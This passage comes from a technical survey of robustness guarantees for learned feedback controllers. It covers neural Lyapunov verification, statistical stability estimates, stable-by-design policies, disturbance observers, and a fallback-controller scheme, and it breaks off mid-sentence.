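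da Silva Lima and Bessa (2026), in *Learning-Based Control of a Single-DOF Aero System*, show why these details matter. They simulated a laboratory rig with two rotors and combined a model-based controller with a learned estimate of the disturbance. Without an added disturbance, the combination tracked its target better than the model-based controller alone. They then added a periodic disturbance that was absent from training, and the average tracking error over 100 runs stayed low. But they describe its amplitude and frequency only as randomly sampled, so a reader cannot judge how severe the test was. The average response also does not show whether any single run went badly or left the range of training states.

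A test report should compare the states visited with the training data, for example by giving the largest value of each coordinate in training and in the test. A simulator already computes these numbers, so recording them takes almost no extra work. A failure inside the training domain suggests a bad fit or too little data in that region, while one outside it may be due to extrapolation or to motors that are too weak. Recovery from outside the domain is evidence that the controller extrapolates well from those particular states.

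Test results should include the failure threshold, the kick size at which half the runs fail, as well as the average score. The average depends on which disturbances the engineer chose. Banuş and colleagues' policies scored 77 percent on kicks of up to 5 meters per second, but they would have scored 100 percent if the tests had stopped at 2. The threshold does not depend on this choice, provided the tests include kicks strong enough to reach it. It should be given for each direction and for several separately trained policies. Survival near the threshold can vary widely between policies, with a standard deviation of 14.7 percentage points for leftward kicks of 4 meters per second.

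A safety limit must be lower than the 50 percent threshold, and finding it takes many runs. If 100 independent runs at one disturbance level all succeed, the true failure rate could still be as high as about 3 percent, at the 95 percent confidence level. Showing with the same confidence that the rate is below 0.1 percent would take about 3,000 runs without a failure, and the result would apply only to the starting states and disturbances sampled.

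## Proving that bounded disturbances cannot push the state out

A proof has to cover every state in a set and every disturbance within a limit, whereas even 3,000 successful runs cover only the states and disturbances that the engineer sampled. An engineer can derive such a proof by hand from a Lyapunov function V, but must first establish how fast V falls and how steep it is throughout the set. For a neural controller, this can rarely be done by hand.

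The engineer proposes a function V, often a second neural network, and writes the required decrease as an inequality over a box of states and disturbances. Software then computes guaranteed bounds on the inequality and splits the box wherever the bounds are too loose. It may complete a proof, find a state that violates the inequality, or run out of time. If it finds such a state, the engineer adds it to the training data and trains again.

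### The condition to check

One widely used program, α,β-CROWN, computes guaranteed bounds on neural networks and other formulas over boxes. Li, Zhong and colleagues (2026), in *Bridging Control with Neural Network Verifier alpha-beta-CROWN*, explain how to apply it to closed loops. Without disturbances, let g(x) = f(x, π(x)) be the next state, let B be a box around the target, and let V be zero at the target and positive elsewhere. For some level ρ and some κ between 0 and 1, the software must prove that every x in B satisfies

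V(x) ≥ ρ, or both V(g(x)) ≤ (1 − κ)V(x) and g(x) ∈ B

Every trajectory that starts in B with V < ρ then keeps both properties and converges to the target.

The condition includes the alternative V(x) ≥ ρ because the program accepts only boxes, while sublevel sets are usually curved. V often doesn't decrease everywhere in the box, even when it is a good Lyapunov function on a smaller set. The alternative exempts states outside that set from the decrease requirement.

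With disturbances, write the next state as f(x, w), with the controller already included in f. The engineer chooses a function ψ that measures the size of a disturbance and allows every w with ψ(w) ≤ v. The software must now prove that every pair of a state in B and a disturbance in a second box satisfies

V(x) > ρ, or ψ(w) > v, or both V(f(x, w)) ≤ (1 − κ)V(x) + ψ(w) and f(x, w) ∈ B

If v ≤ κρ as well, no sequence of allowed disturbances can push the state out of S, the set of states in B with V(x) ≤ ρ, because V is at most (1 − κ)ρ + κρ = ρ after every step. The earlier bound for a persistent disturbance is the special case ψ(w) = L‖w‖. The engineer only has to propose ψ, and the software tests whether it is large enough. The search becomes larger because each component of the disturbance adds a dimension. For a drone with twelve state variables and a three-component wind force, the search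 must cover a 15-dimensional box.

The guarantee depends on the assumed limit v. After a stronger gust, it applies again only if the state is still in S.

### States that jump over the boundary

In discrete time, a single step can carry the state out of the box to a point where V is low again, so a decreasing V does not by itself keep the state inside.

Controller B from the one-state example has such a place. Its fitted value function is

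V̂(x) = x² + x⁴/2 + x⁶/6 − x¹⁰/40

which is 1.64 at the edges of the training domain, x = ±1. It keeps rising for a while beyond the edge and then falls, to 0.32 at x = 1.95. A kick that moves the state from 0.9 to 1.95 lowers V̂ from 1.22 to 0.32, yet the state then goes to infinity. Checking V̂ at the edges would not reveal the danger.

Li and colleagues exclude such jumps by requiring f(x, w) ∈ B. Ledesma Martin and Pauli (2026), in *Learning and Verifying Stabilizing Controllers with Structured Neural Control Lyapunov Functions*, choose a lower level of V instead. Suppose that V falls in one step from every state in a region X other than the target. Let X_outer be a larger region that contains every possible next state from X, and let

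c* = min V(x) over all x in X_outer but outside X

For any positive c below c*, let R be the set of states in X with V(x) < c. From a state in R, the next state is in X_outer and has V < c. Every state in X_outer but outside X has V of at least c*, so the next state is in X, and therefore in R. If the next state from B's training domain could be anywhere out to 1.95, this rule would lower the permitted level from 1.64 to 0.32.

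The argument was made for systems without disturbances, but it extends to systems with them. X_outer must then contain the next states for every allowed w, and V must be below c at every possible next state from R. The method can be conservative, because the minimum may occur at a point that no trajectory from R would reach.

In continuous time, where such jumps cannot happen, Li and colleagues require that V decrease between two levels and that the motion not point outward wherever the larger sublevel set meets a face of the box.

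### Bounding a formula over a box

The restoring rate of controller B is x·h(x), with h(x) = 1 + x⁴/2 − x⁸/8, so x² decreases wherever h is positive and x is not zero. Suppose the software has to prove that h > 0 for every x from 0.5 to 1.5. The simplest method, interval arithmetic, bounds each term separately. On this interval x⁴/2 is at least 0.03 and x⁸/8 is at most 3.20, which gives a lower bound on h of −2.17, while the true minimum is 0.33. The bound is loose because it evaluates x⁴/2 at x = 0.5 but x⁸/8 at x = 1.5.

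Splitting the interval at x = 1 gives a lower bound of 0.91 on the left half, which completes the proof there, and −1.70 on the right half, which needs further splitting. After five splits in total, all six pieces have positive lower bounds. The two pieces nearest 1.5 are only 0.03 wide because h is closest to zero there, so the bounds must be tighter.

Bound propagation in α,β-CROWN uses straight lines instead of fixed ranges. On the interval from 1 to 1.5, the tangent to x⁴/2 at x = 1.3 lies below x⁴/2, and the chord of −x⁸/8 lies below −x⁸/8. Adding 1 to the sum of these two lines gives a line that lies below h. The lowest value of this line on the interval is 0.10, which is positive, so the right half needs no further splits.

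The program does the same for every operation in the network. If the input z of a ReLU unit ranges from ℓ < 0 to u > 0, the unit's output lies below the line u(z − ℓ)/(u − ℓ) and above αz for any α between 0 and 1. The program works backward from the output through V, the dynamics and the controller, combining these lines into one linear function aᵀx + b that lies below the whole formula. A linear function reaches its minimum over a box at a corner, so the minimum is easy to compute.

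Where the minimum is not positive, the program halves the box. One common rule is to split it along the coordinate with the largest product of |aᵢ| and width, which affects the bound most. A graphics processor can handle tens of thousands of boxes at once. Before this search, the program looks for counterexamples by following the gradient from many starting points. If it reaches its time limit without a proof or a counterexample, the result is inconclusive and is not evidence that the controller is unstable.

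dReal, an older and widely used solver, works on logical formulas over real numbers. The engineer enters the negation of the stability condition, and dReal searches for a state that satisfies it. If it can rule out the entire domain, the condition holds. Hu, Liu and Wang (2026), in *Learning Neural Controllers for Nonlinear Systems from Data*, use this type of solver and explain why it needs a bounded domain. It narrows ranges of values step by step, and for formulas with functions such as sine or tanh the question over the whole space is undecidable.

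Wei, Krishnamurthy and Khorrami (2026), in *Learning Robust Control Lyapunov Functions through Lipschitz Neural Networks*, compare dReal and α,β-CROWN with their own verifier, which also uses curvature. They limit the slope of their networks, which lets them compute bounds on the second and third derivatives. For a function Φ on a box with center m and half-widths s,

Φ(x) ≥ Φ(m) − |∇Φ(m)|ᵀs − ½H‖s‖²

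where H bounds the norm of the second derivatives. With n states and a tolerance δ, the worst-case number of boxes grows like (1/δ)ⁿ if the verifier uses only a slope bound, and like (1/δ)^(n/2) with curvature. For eight states, a tolerance ten times finer multiplies the first number by 10⁸ and the second by 10⁴.

On an inverted pendulum with a two-layer V, their verifier proved the decrease condition in 0.7 seconds on a graphics processor, and α,β-CROWN took 4.4 seconds. dReal averaged about 16 minutes in two of four trials and took more than an hour in the other two. α,β-CROWN failed with numerical or internal errors on the decrease condition for the five other systems. These results come from one group testing its own method, and other groups have used α,β-CROWN successfully on similar conditions.

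### Training networks that can pass

A controller and a V trained separately will rarely satisfy the inequality everywhere. Ledesma Martin and Pauli first train the controller to imitate LQR, then train a V for that controller, and finally train both together. The training loss penalizes

max(0, V(f(x, π(x))) − V(x) + δ)

where δ is a safety margin. During training, a gradient search finds states where V rises and adds them to the data. The verifier then checks the whole region, and any violations it finds go into the next round.

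Some forms of V are positive away from the target by construction, so the software only has to verify that V decreases. One is the Polyak–Łojasiewicz network (PLNet), V(x) = ½‖G(x) − G(0)‖², where G is a network whose output changes by at least μ and at most ν per unit of distance between inputs. On an inverted pendulum, this design passed verification after one round in all five runs, while an ordinary network needed 5.4 rounds on average.

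Networks trained on counterexamples can still be slow to verify. Li and colleagues describe an alternative called certified training, which can directly raise the guaranteed lower bound because the bounds from α,β-CROWN are differentiable. In a quadrotor problem, verification was five times faster for the resulting model than for one trained on counterexamples.

Ledesma Martin and Pauli tested six forms of V on the pendulum and on a vehicle following a circular path, both with two states. The nominal training region was a square, with each coordinate between -12 and 12 for the pendulum and between -3 and 3 for the vehicle. With PLNet, the certified set covered an average area of 132 of the square's 576 for the pendulum and 13.6 of 36 for the vehicle. With a quadratic V, the certified areas were 60 and 12.1. Training and verification with PLNet took about four minutes for the pendulum and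 under three minutes for the vehicle on a desktop processor.

Much of the uncertified area may also be stable. The software proved that V falls throughout the square, except in a small neighborhood of the target, but the sublevel sets did not fill the square well. In separate pendulum runs, reducing the ratio ν/μ from 32 to 2 made these sets rounder and raised the certified area from 64 to 262. Ledesma Martin and Pauli warn that too low a ratio may make the network too inflexible to train.

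They also extended the proofs beyond the training region without retraining by checking one surrounding ring after another until a check failed. For the pendulum with PLNet, the verified square reached 28 on average and the certified area grew to 821. A learned controller can therefore have a guarantee outside its training domain if it happens to extrapolate well and software verifies it there. This pendulum is an easy case because the motor's maximum torque is about eight times the largest torque from gravity.

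For the vehicle, the quadratic V was verified over a much larger region than the neural ones. Its verified square reached 6.4 on average, compared with 3.2 to 4.0 for the neural designs, and its certified area was 55.8, compared with 24.2 for PLNet.

### Proofs close to the target

The decrease in V is hardest to prove near the target, as with the conditions of Heydari and Liu. Ledesma Martin and Pauli leave a small neighborhood of the target unverified. They note that proving the decrease only outside this neighborhood can give practical stability under further conditions, but does not prove convergence to the target. Hu and colleagues cover a small ball around the target with a separate proof based on the linearized system.

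Serry, Fitzsimmons and Liu (2026), in *Safe and Robust Domains of Attraction for Discrete-Time Systems*, start from a small ellipsoid and extend it outward. Let P be a quadratic function, N a neural network, and ε a small positive number. Standard analysis first establishes that every trajectory starting with P(x) ≤ a₁ converges. The software then proves three statements for every allowed disturbance w:

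- if a₁ ≤ P(x) ≤ a₂, then P(f(x, w)) ≤ P(x) − ε;
- if N(x) ≤ b₁, then P(x) ≤ a₂ and N(f(x, w)) ≤ b₂;
- if b₁ ≤ N(x) ≤ b₂, then N(f(x, w)) ≤ N(x) − ε.

In the first and third cases, the state must also satisfy any safety constraints, and the next state must stay in the verification box. Every trajectory that starts with N(x) ≤ b₂ then reaches the set N(x) ≤ b₁ in a finite number of steps. That set is inside the larger ellipsoid, from which trajectories converge. The second statement also rules out a jump from the inner set to a point where N(x) > b₂.

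Serry and colleagues certified regions for four systems, three with two states and one with three. The three-state system is a one-meter rod hanging from a loose pivot. The pivot's distance from the center varies between 46 and 54 centimeters. In a model of two connected power generators, the damping coefficient varies between 0.25 and 0.75. Verification with the full disturbance range took 20 to 43 seconds on a data-center graphics processor.

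For three of the systems, networks were also trained on undisturbed dynamics. These networks gave larger certified regions when the software ignored the disturbance. When it included the disturbance, certification failed for the generators and the rod. The networks trained with disturbances were certified for all three systems and gave the largest regions. Preparing their training data took longer (278 seconds instead of 2 for the generators) because each training state needed 1,000 simulated disturbance sequences.

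In all four systems, the disturbance changes a coefficient and has no effect when the state is at the target. The state can therefore converge to the target while the disturbance continues, which it could not do in a steady wind. The theory also allows convergence to a robustly invariant set instead of a point, but Serry and colleagues say finding a first certified region around such a set is still an open problem in general.

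### Persistent disturbances

Wei and colleagues consider disturbances that continue to act at the target. Their system is dx/dt = f(x, u) + Gd, where the matrix G determines which states the disturbance d affects and ‖d‖ ≤ ε(x). At each state, the worst disturbance is the one that raises V fastest. They include it directly in the condition

∇V(x)ᵀf(x, π(x)) + ‖∇V(x)ᵀG‖ ε(x) ≤ −ω(x)

where ω is positive away from the target. The software therefore does not have to search over disturbances. The condition must hold throughout a sublevel set of V, except within a distance μ of the target. If the set contains that ball, no allowed disturbance can push the state out of the set, and the state ends up in a smaller region around the target.

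Controller B, for example, has a restoring rate above 1 for |x| between about 0.83 and 1.46, so V = x² decreases in that range under any disturbance of size at most 1. A state that starts within 1.46 of zero therefore stays within 1.46 and moves to within about 0.83, where the disturbance may keep it moving.

The table gives Wei and colleagues' results for two-layer Lyapunov networks. The fourth column gives the share of the chosen box of states that the certified set covers, and the last gives the time taken on a graphics processor to prove the decrease condition.

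| System | States | Disturbance bound | Certified share of the box | Time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Inverted pendulum | 2 | 0.1 N m plus friction | 72% | 0.7 s |
| Unicycle on a circular path | 2 | 0.1 rad/s | 62% | 1.9 s |
| Third-order system | 3 | 0.1 | 40% | 1.3 s |
| Cart-pole | 4 | 0.02 N of friction | 5.4% | 13 s |
| Planar quadrotor | 6 | 0.003 m/s² | not reported | 8.4 min |
| Robot arm | 8 | 0.025 N | not reported | 9.5 h |

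The certified sets for LQR covered only 23, 51, 0.12 and 0.19 percent of the first four boxes.

The disturbances in the larger systems are tiny. For the two-kilogram quadrotor, 0.003 m/s² corresponds to a sideways force of 0.006 newtons, about the weight of 0.6 grams. By tilting as far as its box of states allows, the quadrotor can accelerate sideways at about 3 m/s² while holding its altitude, so it could counter a disturbance about a thousand times larger than the assumed bound. Wei and colleagues do not claim that this is the largest bound they could certify, but the result provides little evidence about flight in real wind.

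Wei and colleagues acknowledge that the computation required grows rapidly with the number of states and may make verification intractable. They suggest reducing the dimension, splitting large systems into parts and tightening the bounds. Faster hardware helps, but even with a graphics processor, verification time rose from minutes to hours when the number of states increased from six to eight.

### Errors in the model

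All these proofs are about a model. Wei and colleagues reply that the assumed disturbance can include the model's error, provided the engineer has a rigorous bound on it. If the error is zero at the target and changes by at most Kₓ per unit of state and K_u per unit of input, it is at most

(Kₓ + K_uγ)‖x‖

where γ bounds the slope of the controller. They emphasize that the guarantee is only as strong as this bound. If the bound holds with a certain probability, so does the guarantee. Finding the bound is a separate problem that they leave open.

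Hu and colleagues identify the model from data, assuming that the dynamics are a combination Az(x, u) of known functions z with unknown coefficients A. With exact measurements and sufficiently varied data, a matrix calculation recovers A exactly. For imperfect data, they derive conditions that must hold for every model consistent with the measurements. The guarantee requires z to include every function that appears in the true dynamics, though z may also include others. If an engineer left x³ out of z for the one-state plant, the software might certify a controller that fails on the real system.

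### Estimating the stable region from extreme values

When a proof is impractical, an engineer can estimate the stable region by simulating runs from random states and recording V at the start of each run that fails. Let c be the lowest value of V at which a failure can start. Because the sample is finite, the lowest recorded value is almost always above c, so using it as the boundary would overestimate the region's size.

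Extreme-value theory offers a correction. Under fairly general conditions, the gap t between c and the lowest failing value in a large batch approximately follows a Weibull distribution:

Pr(gap > t) ≈ exp(−(t/s)ᵏ)

The engineer records the lowest failing value in each of many batches, fits c, s and k, and chooses a level below the fitted c. Having 95 percent confidence means that if the whole experiment were repeated many times, the chosen level would be below the true c in about 95 percent of the repetitions. It is not the probability that the next flight will succeed.

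The confidence level also assumes that the distribution fits well near c, where there is little data. All the batches can miss a small faulty region, such as the narrow bump in the controller at x = 0.5 discussed earlier.

The number of runs needed grows quickly with the number of states n. Suppose a smooth sublevel set touches the smooth boundary of the region of attraction at one point, where the two surfaces curve differently. The share of random starts that fail and lie within a gap t of c then shrinks like t^((n+1)/2). Halving the typical gap takes twice as many runs for one state, about 23 times as many for eight, and about 91 times for twelve.

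### Conformal bounds when the controller changes

Conformal prediction can supply a disturbance bound from data without assuming a particular distribution. The engineer makes n independent calibration runs with one controller and gives each run a score, such as the largest difference between a measured next state and the model's prediction. Let q be the score in position ⌈(n + 1)(1 − α)⌉ when the scores are in increasing order. For a new run under the same conditions,

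Pr(score ≤ q) ≥ 1 − α

because the new score is equally likely to take any rank among the n + 1 scores, apart from ties. With 99 calibration runs and α = 0.05, q is the 95th smallest score.

If the engineer has proved that S is robustly invariant for every disturbance of size at most q, a new run that starts in S stays there with probability at least 95 percent. This probability is an average over the choice of calibration runs and the new run, so it may be lower for a particular starting state. It applies to a single run of the same length as the calibration runs, so 100 such runs could still include up to five failures on average.

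The guarantee may no longer hold once the engineer changes the controller. The new controller leads the system to different states, where the model may be less accurate, so the old scores are not representative of new runs. One correction uses the total variation distance, which is the largest difference between the probabilities of any set of possible runs under the old and new controllers. If this distance is at most τ, the guaranteed probability falls from 1 − α to 1 − α − τ. With τ = 0.03, the 95 percent in the example becomes 92 percent.

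Another correction enlarges the bound. Suppose the controller's output changes by at most η, and this raises the score of any run by at most Mη when the starting state and external disturbances stay the same. Then the bound q + Mη holds for the new controller with probability at least 1 − α. M can be very large if the feedback loop amplifies small differences, as in the examples by Simchowitz and colleagues.

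The larger bound may require a more cautious controller, which again changes the states that the system visits. The engineer can limit each change in advance or collect new calibration runs after every update. For a guarantee that covers K updates together, the permitted failure probabilities must add up to at most α, for example α/K for each update.

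## Designs that keep the controller valid far from its training data

A strong enough gust can push the state out of a controller's certified region. Engineers who expect such gusts can look for a design whose guarantee extends beyond the fitted region. The options range from a fit that satisfies the stability condition at every state to a second controller that takes over when the learned one becomes unreliable.

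### Polynomials that satisfy the stability condition everywhere

A fitted value function V proves stability on a sublevel set where its HJB residual r(x) is small enough compared with the state cost Q. In *Global Adaptive Dynamic Programming*, Jiang and Jiang require more than this. They replace the HJB equation with the inequality

r(x) = ∇V(x)ᵀf(x) + Q(x) − ¼∇V(x)ᵀg(x)R⁻¹g(x)ᵀ∇V(x) ≤ 0

and impose it at every state. V must also be positive away from the target and grow without limit. Under the controller u = −½R⁻¹gᵀ∇V, V then falls at a rate of at least Q(x) everywhere, so the closed loop converges from every starting state. Its cost from x₀ is at most V(x₀).

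Many functions satisfy the inequality, and the optimal value function is the smallest of them. Jiang and Jiang therefore minimize the integral of V over a bounded set Ω, which contains the states where good performance matters most. Stability does not depend on the choice of Ω.

The one-state system dx/dt = x³ + u with cost x² + u² is simple enough to solve by hand. With V = ax² + bx⁴, the residual is

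r(x) = (1 − a²)x² + 2a(1 − 2b)x⁴ + 4b(1 − b)x⁶

The x² term dominates near the target, so a must be at least 1. The x⁶ term dominates far away, so b must also be at least 1. Setting a = b = 1 gives r = −2x⁴, which is never positive. The controller is then u = −x − 2x³, and the closed loop is dx/dt = −x − x³.

Starting from x = 1, this controller's cost is 2.8 percent above the optimum, while controller B's is only negligibly above it. But B does not recover every state, and its value function violates the inequality even inside the training domain. Controller A has a degree-six value function that satisfies the inequality everywhere, and its cost is only 0.02 percent above the optimum. A higher degree can therefore improve accuracy without losing the global guarantee, provided the coefficients are constrained to satisfy the inequality.

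With several states, it is NP-hard to check that a polynomial of degree four or more is never negative. Jiang and Jiang therefore require the polynomial to be a sum of squares of other polynomials, which is sufficient and much easier to check. Finding suitable coefficients then becomes a semidefinite program, a convex problem that standard software can solve.

The algorithm starts from a polynomial V₀ and a policy u₁ that stabilizes the system from every state. Each pass i has two steps:

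1. Find the Vᵢ with the smallest integral over Ω for which −∇Vᵢᵀ(f + guᵢ) − Q − uᵢᵀRuᵢ and Vᵢ₋₁ − Vᵢ are both sums of squares.
2. Set uᵢ₊₁ = −½R⁻¹gᵀ∇Vᵢ.

The old function Vᵢ is always a valid choice in the next pass, because changing the policy from uᵢ to uᵢ₊₁ only adds (uᵢ₊₁ − uᵢ)ᵀR(uᵢ₊₁ − uᵢ) to the first expression, and this term is a sum of squares. The program therefore always has a solution, and the policy from each pass stabilizes the system from every state, so an engineer can stop after any pass.

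The method can also learn while the system runs, without a model of f and g. The engineer adds a small exploration signal e to the input, and a least-squares fit to the recorded trajectory supplies the polynomials that the program needs. During this phase

dV/dt ≤ −Q(x) + eᵀRe

where V is the function from the previous pass. A bounded exploration signal therefore cannot cause finite escape. The same inequality covers any bounded disturbance that enters through the input, such as an error in motor force. If Q grows without limit, V falls whenever the state is far enough away, so the state stays bounded. A disturbance that enters elsewhere needs a separate check.

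Jiang and Jiang tested the method on the system dx/dt = ax² + bu, where the learner was given only the ranges of a (0 to 0.05) and b (0.5 to 1). The simulation started at x = 2, outside Ω, which was the interval from −1 to 1. The learner updated the policy every five seconds and converged within five updates. At x = 2 the guaranteed cost fell from 200 to 0.80, about 9 percent above the optimum of 0.73. At x = 1, on the boundary of Ω, it was 0.130, about 1 percent above the optimum of 0.129. The fit is less accurate outside Ω, but the stability guarantee is the same.

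The method applies only to polynomial systems for which a suitable V₀ and u₁ exist. These exist for every controllable linear system but not for every nonlinear one, and Jiang and Jiang note that finding them is difficult. A starting policy that works only near the target is not enough, as they show with the system dx/dt = θx³ + u, where θ is positive but unknown, and the starting policy u = −x. For θ = 1, this is the one-state system under LQR. The state could escape during learning, and the improved policy might not work globally either.

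The program also grows quickly with the number of states. In their four-state model of a car's suspension, a V of degree four has 65 coefficients, and with twelve states it would have 1,807. The guarantee also assumes unlimited inputs. At x = 10 the hand-derived controller above calls for an input of −2,010, and a real motor would reach its limit long before that.

### Kernels that follow the state

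A controller that uses the slope of V needs that slope only at the current state. Kamalapurkar, Rosenfeld and Dixon (2015), in *Efficient model-based reinforcement learning for approximate online optimal control*, therefore fit V only in a small neighborhood that moves with the system. Their approximation at a point y near the current state x is

V̂(y) = Σ ŵᵢ k(y, cᵢ(x)), with cᵢ(x) = x + dᵢ(x)

Each kernel k is a basis function with center cᵢ, such as exp(yᵀcᵢ), and the offsets dᵢ keep the centers close to x. If the neighborhood is small enough, n + 2 kernels suffice for a system with n states. A quadrotor with 12 states would need 14 kernels, far fewer than a fit over a large region typically needs.

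The drawback is that the ideal weights depend strongly on the state. In a simplified version of the one-state example, with the single basis function y − x, the ideal weight is the slope of V at x, which is 3.8 at x = 0.9 and 17.0 at x = 1.6. If a kick moves the state from 0.9 to 1.6, a controller that still uses the old weight applies −1.9 against a cubic term of 4.1. The state would then go to infinity in about 0.25 time units unless the learner corrected the weight first.

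The learner must keep adjusting the weights as long as the system moves. Kamalapurkar and colleagues compute the Hamilton-Jacobi-Bellman residual at the current state and at simulated points around it. A recursive least-squares rule adjusts the critic's weights to reduce these residuals and gradually discounts old data. The actor has its own weights, which follow the critic's. The simulated points require a model of the dynamics, but they provide varied data without large exploration signals that would disturb the real system.

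Rosenfeld, Kamalapurkar and Dixon (2015) prove in *State Following (StaF) Kernel Functions for Function Approximation* that, for any compact set of states and any tolerance, the same finite number of kernels is enough to approximate a function to within that tolerance near every state in the set. They also prove that the ideal weights change smoothly as the kernels' centers move, so a learner can track them if it updates often enough.

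Kamalapurkar and colleagues prove stability by adding the squared weight errors to the optimal value function and showing that this sum falls while the combined error is large. The sum may not fall when the error is small, because the fit is imperfect and the ideal weights change with the state. The state and the weight errors therefore end up within some distance of zero but may not reach it, a property called ultimate boundedness.

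The proof also holds only inside a ball of fixed radius, because its constants are maximum values over that ball. Moving the kernels avoids having to fit V over the whole operating region at once, but the region must still be bounded. If a gust pushes the state out of the ball, the guarantee no longer applies. A smaller gust still reduces the margin, both by moving the state and by making the current weights less accurate.

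Shrinking the neighborhood reduces the number of kernels but also makes the simulated points nearly identical, so they carry less information about the weights. Kamalapurkar and colleagues therefore cannot make the neighborhood arbitrarily small.

In the first simulation, three kernels sat at the corners of a triangle around a two-dimensional state, 0.47 from the state at the start and 0.007 from it at the target. The state converged and the input approached the optimum. This is weak evidence of robustness because the simulation had no external disturbance and the system converges from every state without any control. It converges because, with zero input, the function ½x₁² + x₂² falls at a rate of at least x₁² + x₂².

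Moving kernels have no memory, so the learner loses what it knew about a region once the state leaves. Deptula and colleagues keep a permanent fit V̂₁ on a set around the target and use a moving fit V̂₂ elsewhere. In a band of width ℓ around the set, they blend the two:

V̂ = λ(x)V̂₁ + (1 − λ(x))V̂₂

where λ falls smoothly from 1 to 0 across the band. If both fits are within ε of V, so is the blend. The controller uses the slope, however, and the changing λ can add an error of up to πε/ℓ to it with the cosine-shaped blend that they suggest. A wide band keeps this error small. They simulated systems with up to ten states, and their guarantee is again ultimate boundedness.

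More recent work improves the model but still relies on a bounded set. *Lyapunov-based adaptive deep system identification for approximate dynamic programming* (Makumi, Patil and Dixon, 2025) learns unknown dynamics with a deep network and updates all its layers during operation. In simulation, the learned dynamics had roughly half the error of those from a method that updates only the last layer in real time. The network approximates the dynamics on a compact set, and the state is guaranteed to stay there only if it starts in a suitable smaller set.

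### Policies that are stable whatever the network learns

Another approach limits the harm the network can do if it is wrong. It starts with a plant that is already stable, meaning that inputs and disturbances with a finite total size produce a state with a finite total size. The total size of a sequence is the sum of |xₜ|ᵖ over all steps, for some fixed p, so a state with a finite total size must converge to zero.

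With an exact model, the controller can recover each disturbance after it has acted:

wₜ = xₜ − f(xₜ₋₁, uₜ₋₁)

A learned controller for a stable plant can compute its input from the disturbances instead of the states, as u = M(w), where M is any stable operator. Because the disturbances do not depend on past inputs, the controller's errors cannot build up through feedback. If the total disturbance is finite, the total input is also finite, and the plant's state converges to zero.

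Galimberti, Furieri and Ferrari-Trecate (2024), in *Parametrizations of All Stable Closed-loop Responses*, prove that, for a class of stable plants, every stable operator gives a stable closed loop, and restricting the search to stable operators excludes no achievable stable closed loop. An engineer can therefore optimize the operator's parameters freely, and stopping training early still leaves a stable controller. Their framework also covers controllers that measure only some of the plant's outputs.

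In practice the engineer searches a limited family of operators, because no known family of networks can approximate all stable operators and only those. It is also hard for a policy that sees only disturbances to reproduce a simple response to the state. Furieri, Shenoy and colleagues (2025), in *MAD*, address both problems by splitting the input into a magnitude and a direction:

uₜ = |Mₜ(w) + aₜ(x₀)| · Dₜ(x), with |Dₜ(x)| ≤ 1

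The sequence aₜ depends only on the starting state and has a finite total size. D can be any network that reads the state, as long as its output stays within the limit. The input can then never exceed the size of aₜ, so its total size is finite however badly D extrapolates.

For example, take the plant xₜ₊₁ = 0.5xₜ + uₜ and a magnitude of 5 × 0.9ᵗ. If D pushes in the same wrong direction at every step, a state that starts at zero reaches about 7.6 and then returns to zero. The guarantee rules out divergence but permits a large excursion, which could still cause a crash.

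Without a model, the controller cannot recover the disturbance w, and only the term |aₜ(x₀)| · Dₜ(x) remains. This version requires knowing only that the plant is stable, so it works with ordinary reinforcement learning. But its magnitude is set by the initial state x₀ and fades over time. In the example, the largest possible input after 50 steps is 0.026, so the controller can do almost nothing about a gust that arrives then, and recovery depends on the plant's own stability.

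With an approximate model, the recovered disturbance contains model error, and this error depends on the input. That restores a feedback loop, so the operator must respond weakly enough to keep it stable. Furieri and colleagues prove that

γ(M) < 1 / (γ(Δ)(γ(F) + 1))

is sufficient, where γ is the largest ratio of output size to input size, Δ is the model error and F is the plant's response. If γ(Δ) = 0.1 and γ(F) = 4, the operator's gain must be below 2. The bound on Δ must hold for all states and inputs, so a model that is accurate only on its training domain does not supply it. Galimberti and colleagues acknowledge that engineers probably will not know the size of the model error, and suggest lowering the operator's gain until the loop becomes stable.

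All of this requires a stable plant. A fading input cannot keep an unstable plant stable against a late gust, so an engineer must first add a base controller and treat the stabilized loop as the new plant. Galimberti and colleagues also present a theorem for adding a learned operator to a base controller. They motivate it with unstable plants, but the theorem as stated still assumes a form of stability for the plant itself.

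The base controller must also work far from the target. LQR does not in the one-state example, so a learned policy built on top of it would have no global guarantee. The networks with a built-in LQR gain also lack one. The polynomial controller u = −x − 2x³ would be a suitable base.

Furieri and colleagues tested their policies in simulation on two vehicles that must pass through a narrow corridor without colliding. A simple proportional controller already brought both vehicles to their goals, but with collisions. Training used starting positions from which the vehicles had to cross paths, and a second test swapped those positions. The new policies nearly matched an ordinary neural policy in both tests, with and without a model. A policy that used only disturbances did clearly worse after the swap. The guarantee covers stability but not collision avoidance, which the policies learned only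 through the training objective.

### Estimating the disturbance during operation

A controller can also estimate a disturbance and cancel it. For measured position x₁, velocity x₂ and an unknown acceleration d, the observer in the quadrotor tests by Zhang and colleagues computes

dx̂₁/dt = x̂₂ + β₁(x₁ − x̂₁)

dx̂₂/dt = F + Bu + d̂ + β₂(x₁ − x̂₁)

dd̂/dt = β₃(x₁ − x̂₁)

where F + Bu is the acceleration that the model predicts. If the aircraft keeps moving differently from the prediction, d̂ changes until the difference disappears. The controller then subtracts d̂ from its commanded acceleration.

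The estimate converges to a constant disturbance but lags behind a changing one. If all three of the observer's decay rates are ω, a disturbance that changes at a steady rate ρ leaves an error of 3ρ/ω. With ω = 10 per second, an acceleration that changes by 2 m/s² every second leaves an error of 0.6 m/s². A larger ω reduces the lag but amplifies measurement noise.

When Zhang and colleagues add the network's prediction of d, the observer only has to estimate the network's error. They limit the network's slope to keep this error from changing too fast for the observer to estimate. Their proof of ultimate boundedness also assumes that the disturbance and the control input change at limited rates, so it does not cover a sudden gust.

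The flights described earlier used a slope limit of 1. Halving the limit raised the average altitude error over flat ground from 0.37 to 0.71 centimeters but cut the error beside the sloping ground from 1.53 to 0.63 centimeters, about the same as with the observer alone.

The observer also makes it possible to collect data in new conditions. Zhang and colleagues retrained the network on 30 seconds of fast flight near the ground, using the combined estimate as the training target. This cut the error in such flight from 4.09 to 0.89 centimeters, which is less than half the error with the observer alone. The result is good evidence that estimation and retraining can extend a controller's useful range. However, canceling a disturbance still requires enough thrust, and the observer cannot undo a displacement that has already happened.

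### Switching to a fallback controller

An engineer can also leave the learned controller unchanged and switch temporarily to a fallback controller π_b when the state approaches the edge of the learned controller's valid region. Heydari suggests this for controllers that learn during operation, and software engineers call it the Simplex architecture. The fallback needs a Lyapunov function V_b and a region S_b, where V_b(x) ≤ c, that is proven to be invariant under π_b for every disturbance up to some size w̄.

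At each step a monitor uses the model to predict the next state under the learned controller π. It allows π to act only if the predicted state is in S_b and

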